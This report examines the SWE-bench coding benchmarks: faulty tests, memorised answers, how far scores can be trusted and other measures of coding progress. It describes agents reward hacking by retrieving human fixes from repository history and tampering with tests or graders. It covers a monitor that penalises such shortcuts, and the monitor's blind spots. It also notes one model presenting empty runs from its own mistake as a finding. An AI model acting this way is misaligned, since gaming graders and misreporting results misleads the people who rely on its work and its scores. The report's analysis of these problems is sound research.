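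Some wrong patches ended up in the examples that models learned to imitate. Rajan used models to compare successful trajectories with the correct fixes, and they classified 6.9 percent of 873 SWE-smith trajectories and 5.4 percent of 485 R2E-Gym trajectories as wrong. In one R2E-Gym case, a web framework had an option to stop it from setting a cookie for every subdomain of a site, but the patched code set the cookie anyway. When a second model reviewed the SWE-smith cases, its verdicts mostly matched the first model's, but it classified a further 32 patches as wrong.

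### What faulty tests teach a model

Under GRPO, a narrow test could teach a model to guess. If five of eight attempts at pylint-4551 fixed the diagrams correctly, but only one of those five happened to use the function name the test requires, `get_annotation`, that attempt would have an advantage of +2.65. The other seven, including four correct fixes, would have −0.38. Training would therefore make the lucky name more likely and the other correct solutions less likely.

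A weak test can give partial and complete fixes the same reward. If two of eight attempts fix a bug fully, two fix only the case in the test and four fail, all four passing attempts have an advantage of +1.00. If the partial fix is easier to find, training may make it more common than the complete one.

Both effects follow from the formula, but the formula does not show how much damage faulty tests do in practice. Several experiments measured this by changing the training tasks and then testing the models on new tasks.

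*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* compared training on two sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks with similar pass rates. One was a sample of the original tasks, and the other contained only tasks that had passed the audit, a few of them after a repair. The model trained on the second set scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three runs. The two sets shared 314 tasks, so the difference came from replacing the other 198.

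Removing tasks that the model never solved did not produce this gain. The unfair tasks among them had done little harm, since the model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts fail. More harm probably came from unfair tasks that the model sometimes solved, which accounted for about a fifth of the groups of attempts it could learn from. A filter based on pass rates keeps these tasks because their pass rates resemble those of good tasks.

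In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used a model to remove tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the task before reinforcement learning. This improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

The evidence on weak tests is less consistent. In the SWE-Gym audit, about 26 percent of the distinct patches that passed were wrong. The researchers added tests that caught a quarter of these, trained another model and found no detectable change in its scores on new tasks. Liu and colleagues found an improvement from stronger tests, even though the model passed fewer training tasks. But according to *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, they made each comparison with a single training run, so chance could account for some of the gain. The tests added in the SWE-Gym experiment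 still missed most of the wrong patches, so that experiment does not show that weak tests are harmless.

Another experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), used short programming exercises instead of whole repositories. In a preregistered analysis, Rajan reports that weak tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on new exercises. Overall, the measured harm from unfair tests is small, and the harm from weak tests remains uncertain. None of these scores directly measures whether a model has learned to guess names or to prefer partial fixes.

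### Answers in the repository's history

Reward hacking means getting a high score from a grader without doing the intended task. In 2025, SWE-bench users discovered that agents could sometimes do this by finding the human fix in the repository. A Git repository can contain commits made after the version in use. SWE-bench's maintainers had tried to hide these later commits but missed some, so agents exploring a project's history could come across the solution.

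The maintainers described the problem as an ordinary bug and corrected the environments. They said it seemed to affect only recent models, which partly explained why nobody had noticed it sooner, and suggested that reward hacking during training might have caused the behaviour. They also began making agents' trajectories easier to inspect. Programmers often read old commits to learn why code looks the way it does, so an agent that does the same is not necessarily cheating.

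Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a stricter set-up to evaluate agents. It replaces the project's history with a single commit before the agent starts and restores the original only for grading. It also blocks internet access except for downloading packages, because a public project's later fixes are available online.

The Qwen team had also removed later commits from its training environments and disabled internet access for tasks that did not need it, but its model still found shortcuts. In *The Verification Horizon*, the team reports that about 60 percent of the model's training attempts passed. The model retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3 percent of attempts, and 72.3 percent of those passed. Attempts in which it interfered with the tests or the grading program passed less often, perhaps because the model tried this mainly when it was stuck.

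The team then built a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt, including commands, internet access and edited files. When an attempt matches a known type of shortcut, the system reduces its reward. The team trained one model with the monitor and one without, and tested both on three benchmarks. In the results below, a clean pass is one in which the monitor found no shortcut.

| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor in training | Clean passes, no monitor in training | All passes, monitor in training | Clean passes, monitor in training |
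|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

The model trained without the monitor scored higher on all three benchmarks by the usual measure, but more than half of its passes on Verified involved a shortcut. Late in training, its clean passes fell sharply while its overall pass rate stayed high. This is direct evidence that rewarding a model only for passing tests can make it rely on shortcuts.

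The results are weaker evidence of how well either model can program, because an attempt does not count as clean if the model looked up a solution, even though it might have been able to fix the bug without it. The monitor also both helped to train the second model and judged it, so any shortcut it did not recognise would not appear in the results. To reduce this risk, the Qwen team regularly has another model examine recent attempts and adds any new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

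Rajan also points to research suggesting that models that learn reward hacking in coding environments can misbehave in other settings. The Qwen experiment measured only coding tasks.

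## Contamination: benchmark answers in training data

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a tested model's training data. A model trained on a fix can reproduce it from memory, and its attempt may look like ordinary work, whereas an agent that looks up the fix during a test leaves a record of the search. SWE-bench is especially exposed to contamination because all of its answers were public before the benchmark existed.

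### Three kinds of overlap

Discussions of contamination often fail to distinguish three kinds of training. The Django bug described earlier, which let usernames end in an invisible line break, can illustrate them.

A model may train on the benchmark's own answers, either from the patch that replaced the dollar sign or from a later copy of Django that contains the corrected line. It may also train on other tasks from the same repository. After repairing a few hundred other Django bugs, it has probably learned that the username check is in `validators.py`, even if it has never seen this fix. Or it may train on tasks of the same format from other repositories, such as bugs in pandas, and learn to reproduce a bug before fixing it and to run the existing tests afterwards.

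Only training on the answers is contamination. Knowing Django well is a real ability that is useful for maintaining Django. It inflates the score only when people read the score as a measure of general programming ability. Epoch AI, a research group, describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known repositories, and questions whether its results carry over to private code. Practice with the format teaches some skills that apply to any bug and others, such as using one scaffold's editing tool, that may help only on similar tests.

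*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses the term "contamination" more broadly and classifies leaks by the defence that each one defeats. A leak is direct if keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented it, as when a model trains on a copy of the SWE-bench dataset. Training on Django's own code is derivative contamination, which secrecy would not have prevented because the benchmark's answers came from that code. In distributional contamination, the test items are new, but their pattern is so familiar that the model can skip the intended reasoning.

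### What the training gyms left out

Jimenez et al., Pan et al. and Yang et al. all took their main training tasks from projects other than the 12 in SWE-bench. Training on SWE-Gym therefore improved results on SWE-bench Verified without practice on any of the tested projects, and the existence of these training sets is not evidence that benchmark answers leaked.

The SWE-smith paper's list of repository licences includes Flask, one of SWE-bench's 12 projects. Flask may be listed because of the cost comparison described earlier, and in any case it supplies only 11 of SWE-bench's tasks.

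Excluding repositories also controls only the researchers' own training data. They started from models such as CodeLlama and Qwen, which had already been trained on large amounts of public code.

Overlap can be easy to find when the data are open. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) trained models, partly on SWE-bench tasks, to find the file responsible for a bug. By comparing task numbers, they found that their training set contained 384 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified but none of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, so they used Lite for their main results.

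### How answers get into training data

The most obvious source of contamination is the repository code. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchChecker* that developers usually train on recent copies of repositories to keep their models current with software. A copy from 2024 normally still includes a fix merged in 2019. The training data then contains the answer, which is the corrected code, even though it lacks the issue and the patch. Wu and colleagues examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found more than 85 percent of their source repositories in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of training code. Those repositories still contained more than half of the fixes.

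Release notes and issue discussions are also sources of contamination. Release notes list new features and often name new functions. SWE-bench leaves out later comments on an issue, but a web crawler gathering training data can still collect them. Researchers also publish trajectories, as Pan and colleagues did for SWE-Gym. Those trajectories concern other repositories, but a published record of a successful attempt at a SWE-bench task would contain a working fix and the steps leading to it.

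Benchmark answers can also enter training data in paraphrased form. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes how paraphrased questions from GPQA, a science test, got into a model's training data in both English and machine-translated German. Outside users found the questions after the model's release. The developers had tracked benchmark scores throughout training, but the scores rose slowly and looked like ordinary progress.

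### OpenAI's probe

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One, django-14725, asks for web forms that can edit existing records without creating new ones. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not name. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which matches Django's release notes. The model still had to write the feature, but its code would have failed without that name. Tests that require details missing from the issue therefore give an extra advantage to models trained on the answers.

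To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's number, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

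Each model reproduced part of a reference fix or task text. Gemini 3 Flash received only the number of the Django username task and wrote the corrected regular expression with the right line numbers. GPT-5.2 saw part of a sentence saying that Django's login code should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition from the reference fix, which also checks for a missing password.

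Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in an astropy task and quoted a comment from the code word for word. The fix deletes that comment and the code below it, so the example clearly shows that Claude had memorized code from an old version of astropy, but it is weaker evidence that Claude was trained on the fix.

The probe shows that all three models had seen some of the benchmark's material. It does not show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, and a model that recalls a patch after persistent questioning might not recall it while working normally. The same method revealed fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

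### Other tests of memory

Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers look for memorization indirectly. A common method is to ask a model for something it should be unable to work out from the information it is given.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models an issue and the name of the project, but no code, and asked which file needed editing. They then compared Verified with other sets of tasks. OpenAI's o3 did best:

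| Tasks | Correct file, all issues | Correct file, issues with no path or import statement |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

(These figures come from the paper's charts. Its text gives a slightly lower maximum for other popular projects, 53 percent.)

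A correct answer alone is weak evidence of memorization. Programmers name files after what the files do, so anyone might guess `auth/login.py` from a complaint about logging in. The differences between the rows are more informative. The first drop, from 76 to 69 percent, could be due to OpenAI's reviewers having removed tasks with vague issues from Verified. That doesn't explain the next drop, to 59 percent on newer issues from the same projects. But some of those issues may concern files that didn't exist when o3's training ended, which could also lower its accuracy.

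On newer issues, o3 did only slightly better with SWE-bench's projects than with others. This suggests that having seen the specific tasks, or at least code from the same period, mattered more than general familiarity with the projects. The paper argues that both kinds of memory contributed.

In another test, the researchers deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to rewrite them. They measured the share of five-token sequences in each answer that also appeared in the real function (a token is a word or part of a word). For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9 percent on Verified, 18.2 percent on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9 percent on other projects. On newer issues, most models' versions were closer to the buggy function than to the corrected one.

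In a third test, models received the lines just before a change and had to continue from there. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6 percent of Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7 percent. Some changes are short enough to guess, though, and the paper gives no comparable figure for other sets of tasks.

Such measures need a baseline because code is repetitive. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) used a similar test and found that models correctly predicted nearly half of the five-token sequences even in new repositories. Scores were higher on Defects4J, an old and widely used collection of Java bugs. According to the paper, no single measure gives a complete picture of a leak.

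Wu and colleagues combined evidence from models with evidence from repositories. They first look for snippets that occur repeatedly in one project but rarely elsewhere, and whose endings are hard to guess. They show a model the beginning of each snippet and count how often it produces the right ending. If a model that had never read the project would succeed with probability P₀, the chance of at least k successes in n tries is

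p = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tries out of n. Suppose P₀ is 0.1 and n is 20. The model should then succeed about twice. Six or more successes would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time, so they suggest that it has read the project.

Next, BenchChecker checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cut-off, the date its data ends. If the code has changed too much for a simple comparison, the program puts the later version into the old project and runs the task's tests. In Wu and colleagues' trial on three open models with known training data, the method wrongly flagged fewer than 10 percent of clean tasks.

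After the flagged tasks were removed from published leaderboard results, the resolve rates of the ten best systems fell by more than 20 percent of their original value on the Verified tasks that should take an engineer one to four hours. That group has at most 45 tasks, so the drop amounts to only a few tasks per system. The remaining tasks may also be harder, since their fixes did not survive in the code, perhaps because programmers later had to rewrite them.

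The drop shrank from about 40 percent for 2023 models to 5 percent for 2025 models. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models rely less on memory. But part of the change may be because stronger models solve most tasks of both kinds, which leaves less room for a difference.

### Disguising the repositories

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, changing how a repository looks while keeping its behaviour the same. They first tested memory much as OpenAI had, but with human judges. The researchers revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and asked what it remembered. For every model, the judges found clear signs of memory on more than 65 percent of Verified tasks, and recall of the actual patch or tests on more than 18 percent. Some of the weaker signs, such as naming the right file, could have been good guesses.

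Their main experiment, SchrodingerRepo, disguises a task in four ways:

- A language model rewords the issue.
- A translation program renames the project's files, functions and classes. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The program translates the agent's commands back before running them.
- Functions appear in a different order within the files that need fixing.
- A model rewrites the code around the bug without changing what it does.

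After the last two changes, the researchers ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and that everything else still worked. They generated three versions of each disguise and averaged the results.

| Model | Original | Names changed | All four disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
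| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% |

Resolve rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop, Gemini's, is not comparable with the others because Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization. Changing names had the largest effect of any single disguise, and rewording the issue had almost none.

More than 80 percent of the agents' extra actions went into exploring the repository. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions on the original version and 217 on the disguised one, although it submitted the same patch both times.

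These drops might mean only that misleading names make any repository harder to understand. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release. It resolved 17.27 percent both with and without the disguises, which supports the view that the drop on Verified came from lost familiarity. But the check used one model, which solved 19 tasks in each condition, so the same proportional drop as on Verified would have been four or five tasks, which random variation could have masked.

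Chen, Lao and colleagues also caution that a drop in performance after renaming files need not mean that a model memorised anything, because file names are legitimate evidence about where a bug is. In their experiments, hiding file names sharply reduced GPT-4.1-mini's ability to find the right file, while the performance of the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol held steady.

SchrodingerRepo also cannot distinguish knowing the answer from knowing the project. New names would make it harder to use either kind of knowledge.

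### What practice on one project is worth

An experiment in the SWE-smith paper comes closer to measuring the effect of knowing a project. Yang and colleagues took a version of sympy from just before January 2022 and inserted 1,276 bugs by changing its syntax trees. They produced 700 successful trajectories from these bugs and trained models on them. They then tested the models on the 22 sympy tasks in Verified that were created after that date, so the training code did not contain the fixes for the test tasks.

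The SWE-smith model with 32 billion weights improved from 33.3 to 42.4 percent on these tasks. A model with 7 billion weights reached 21.2 percent after training on the sympy trajectories, compared with 13.6 percent after training on 700 trajectories from 100 projects. The smaller model's results are a cleaner comparison because both versions had the same amount of training, whereas the larger model's 700 trajectories were added to its earlier training.

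Both gains amount to about two of the 22 tasks. The percentages are consistent with three runs of each task, with the larger model's successes rising from 22 to 28 out of 66. The sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but both models improved. Performance on other projects fell slightly. A developer could therefore probably raise its SWE-bench score by practising on the 12 tested projects, without training on any benchmark answers.

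### Defences

As a defence, Jimenez and colleagues proposed in the original SWE-bench paper continually adding tasks and testing each model on issues newer than its training data. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench now do this. It keeps the fixes out of the model's training data but does not remove the advantage of knowing the project or the format. The new tasks also age, so each generation of models needs another set, often a small one, and scores on different sets are hard to compare.

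Comparing older and newer tasks is another test for contamination, with varying results. Jimenez and colleagues found that Claude 2, when given the right files, resolved 4.87 percent of tasks from before 2023 and 4.23 percent of later ones. A modest effect would be hard to see at such low rates. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) tested models on bugs in LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well on bugs fixed after their release as on earlier ones. But the newer bugs may have been easier, and experts rejected all the passing patches from one of the two scaffolds.

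Private tasks offer stronger protection if the underlying code is also private. SWE-bench Pro therefore includes a commercial part as well as public tasks. OpenAI recommends having experts write tasks privately, as in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, where trained reviewers also grade the answers. This costs much more than collecting pull requests, and outsiders cannot check the tasks for the kinds of faults they found in Verified.

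OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings for benchmarks that have to be public. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters placed in every file of a benchmark so that developers can find and discard any training document that contains it. This works only if developers filter their data and people who copy the tasks also copy the string. The original repositories, such as Django's, also contain the answers but carry no canary string. To remove every SWE-bench answer, a developer would have to leave out recent versions of 12 popular projects that its customers use.

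Developers can also search training data for long runs of words that match a benchmark. The German and English model's developers adopted this check after their GPQA leak. It would not reliably have caught that leak, because paraphrased questions share few long runs of words with the originals. Their other new rule, to accept only approved parts of datasets, addresses the cause more directly.

SchrodingerRepo is another option because it can disguise a repository differently for each test. The disguises make testing more expensive, since agents read 2 to 3.5 times as much text on SWE-bench Verified, and they remove useful names along with familiar ones.

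Outsiders can rarely tell which of these precautions a developer took. Angulo and colleagues had two people review what 41 model reports and evaluation papers disclosed about contamination. The reviewers often disagreed about which questions applied to a document, but they found no document that addressed all five types of leak.

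## Whether higher scores mean better software engineering

In 2023, the best model in the original experiments resolved about 2 percent of SWE-bench. By September 2026, the top model resolved 97 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that companies quote such scores when they launch models and use them to decide which models to buy. He imagines an engineering director reorganising a team around a model because it scored 70 percent. Whether that is wise depends on how much of the score reflects skill that carries over to the team's own code.

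### Three years of scores

| Date | Tasks | Leading score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench, full set | 1.96% (Claude 2) |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (GPT-4o) |
| August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% |
| September 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 97.0% (Claude Opus 5) |

These results come from different testers and scaffolds, so they are only roughly comparable. Part of the first jump came from the switch to Verified, since GPT-4o scored only 16 percent on the full set. Testing conditions also affected later scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits (how much text a model may process) in its own version of the Verified test. When it reran key models, their scores rose significantly.

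Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reaching the higher figure in June 2026, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Outsiders can reproduce at least some of the scores that companies report. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it matched OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.4 when it ran the model in OpenAI's own coding tool.

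### OpenAI's two withdrawals

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, arguing that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. OpenAI had good evidence of unfair tests and contamination, but it did not measure how much of the recent gain came from either. It recommended SWE-bench Pro but warned that Pro was not perfect.

OpenAI retracted that recommendation on 8 July 2026, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Critics on social media pointed out that xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Pro. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reports their complaint that OpenAI trusted the ranking until its model fell behind, then blamed the test.

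The sequence of events only partly supports this. OpenAI had lost the lead by June, when Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3 percent and GPT-5.5 58.6 percent. But OpenAI had attached a note about memorisation to its own Pro score when it launched GPT-5.5 in April, as Ganhotra records. Faulty tests also lower every model's score, not just OpenAI's, so the audit gives OpenAI no obvious excuse for being almost 22 points behind.

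The audit's main finding is credible, even though commercial interest may have influenced when OpenAI published it. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and the repaired version of Pro that followed in October has 89 fewer tasks. But OpenAI did not list the tasks it considered broken, so outsiders could not check its individual verdicts.

### How high an honest score could go

OpenAI's audits make it possible to estimate the highest score that a solver could reach without inside knowledge. Suppose that a skilled programmer who has never seen the fixes fails all 82 of the Verified tasks that OpenAI found faulty and solves the other 418. The score is then

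418 / 500 = 83.6 percent.

For Pro, the calculation must exclude tasks whose only fault is weak tests, since those raise scores instead of limiting them. Weak tests were the main fault in about 30 of the 200 tasks that the agent-assisted review called broken, and in about 69 of the 249 that the engineers did. The two reviews' counts of broken tasks differed by 49, but their counts of tasks that were unfair to the solver differed by only about 10.

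| | Verified | Pro, agent-assisted review | Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks unfair to the solver | 82 | about 170 | about 180 |
| Score from solving only the rest | 83.6% | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Highest reported score | 97.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Fewest unfair tasks a model with that score passed | 67 | about 26 | about 36 |

The top Verified score in February 2026, 80.9 percent, was just below the estimated ceiling. This fits OpenAI's suspicion that faulty tasks were holding scores back, but models had not necessarily solved nearly all the fair tasks. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If those were among the 82 faulty tasks, a model that also passed them and scored 80.9 percent would have solved at most 374 of the 418 fair ones.

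The 97.0 percent score from September is much harder to explain. Even if Claude Opus 5 solved every fair task, it must also have passed at least 67 of the 82 unfair ones (82 percent). On Pro, the best model needed to pass only about 15 to 20 percent of the unfair tasks.

A model can pass an unfair task honestly, for example by inferring a required function name from similar code nearby. OpenAI called the faulty Verified tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable. The audit selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 attempts, so o3 may have solved some of the faulty ones a few times. Still, a model seems unlikely to guess correctly on four out of five such tasks. Memorised fixes probably helped, and the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

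The ceiling could also be too high, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. A task with an unfair test would have been left out of the audit if o3 had memorized the fix and passed every time. The same applies to the 445 Pro tasks that the automatic filter did not flag.

### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

A patch that passes the tests may still be one that no project would accept. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench, to review 296 patches from five models as if they were ordinary pull requests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass.

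Reviewers differ in their standards, so METR mixed 47 of the original human patches with the models' patches without identifying them. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them years before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. A model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50 percent.

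After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Wang and colleagues had estimated that wrong patches inflated scores by about six points. METR's gap is wider partly because maintainers also object to working code that is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions. In other cases, the maintainers found that a passing patch did not fix the issue or broke something else.

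METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one try, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might also have prevented many complaints about style. However, the maintainers disregarded the patches' lack of new tests, which favored the models.

METR assumed that patches that failed SWE-bench's tests would also fail review. It checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit suggests that the tests reject valid patches more often than that, but 27 issues are too few to determine how often.

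The study also contains evidence of progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to having only stylistic faults. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality, which SWE-bench's tests do not measure. Acceptance rates seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result is fragile, because the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that held the record at release.

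### A benchmark based on maintainers' standards

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the same question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. A maintainer lists the faults that would block a merge, and a patch with any of these scores 0. Otherwise, the patch's score depends on a weighted list of further criteria, some of which a language model judges.

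FrontierCode also addresses some weaknesses of SWE-bench's tests. When a correct patch uses a different function name from the reference solution, a model can adapt the tests to fit it. The benchmark runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. To find gaps in the grading, task authors try to get a wrong solution accepted and a correct one rejected. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts wrong patches 81 percent less often than SWE-bench Pro does.

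When FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. Because each set contains the next, these averages imply scores of roughly 87 percent on the easiest 50 tasks and 55 percent on the middle 50. These two figures are approximate because Lu and colleagues picked the model's best setting for each set separately. The much-quoted 13.4 percent is the score on the third of the benchmark that Cognition selected for difficulty.

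One task shows how strict the grading is. The task was to send all of a C++ project's warnings through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer treated this as a reason to block the merge, so the patch scored 0. In a real review, the reviewer would probably have left one comment and the author would have quickly fixed the problem.

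Cognition, which sells coding agents, keeps the tasks private. This protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking in detail its claims about grading errors. A later version of the benchmark also gives 0 to runs that looked up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

### Results on newer tasks

If high scores came mainly from memory, models should do much worse on issues that appeared after their training, such as those SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live keep adding. But models can also score lower on new tasks because those tasks are harder.

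In the experiment by Chen, Yang and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.4-mini resolved 46.8 percent of Verified but only 17.3 percent of 110 tasks created after its release. Memorization may not explain most of that difference. GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI reduced SWE-bench to Verified, so differences in how carefully people selected the tasks could produce a gap almost as large.

The same researchers' disguised repositories give a better comparison because their tasks are closer in difficulty to the originals. Scores on these repositories fell by only 6 to 14 points.

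### Progress on longer tasks and real work

Measures that do not use SWE-bench also show rapid improvement. METR estimates how long each task in its own collection takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In a common form of such a curve, the chance of success on a task of length t is

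P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the length at which it succeeds half the time.

Time horizons rose quickly while Verified scores were almost flat. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Verified could hardly measure such a change, because reviewers expected only 45 of its 500 tasks to take an engineer more than an hour. So the benchmark probably understated progress in this period, even if memorisation had inflated its scores.

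*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Memorised SWE-bench patches cannot explain success on these tasks, but practice on automatically graded programming tasks could have helped, because much of METR's collection is graded similarly.

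Models perform worse where no program can check the answer. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues report that models have improved on tasks that are hard to score.

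Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing charts. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements it sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of runs produced nothing, and it then presented these empty runs as a discovery about those models.

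*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that a month later, six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still fell short of the employee standard. That standard is high, since work fails if a colleague would have to correct it. The tests do show some progress. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

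The Remote Labor Index, CAIS's collection of paid freelance projects, also uses human judges, who decide whether a client would accept the model's work as at least equal to a professional's. CAIS's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5 percent at the index's release to 15.8 percent with Claude Fable 5. As on SWE-bench, the rise reflects both better models and better scaffolds. Most of the projects are in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design, so the index is better evidence of general progress than of programming skill.

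### What accounts for the rise

Most of the rise in Verified scores probably reflects real improvement at fixing bugs. DeepSeek-v4-Flash resolved 72.8 percent of the tasks normally and 66.8 percent after Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the repositories in four ways. GPT-4o resolved 33.2 percent in 2024 without any disguise. About 34 of the 40 points between the two models, or 85 percent, therefore remained without the familiar names and wording. Better scaffolds may explain some of those 34 points, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash may still have remembered some tasks despite the disguises.

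The last part of the rise in scores is the most doubtful. The leading score rose 63.8 points between August 2024 and September 2026, and 13.4 of those points are above the estimated ceiling for an honest solver. If memory and lucky guesses account for all 13.4, about 50 points remain for ability, practice and scaffolds together. Also subtracting the 6 to 14 points that models lost on disguised repositories would leave 36 to 44, but this probably counts some memorised fixes twice. These estimates are rough and apply only to fairly short repairs in 12 well-known Python projects.

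Weak tests probably account for less of the rise in scores than of the scores themselves, because they were already passing wrong patches in 2024. Their effect could still have grown if reinforcement learning taught models to find shortcuts, as it did in the Qwen team's experiment without a monitor.

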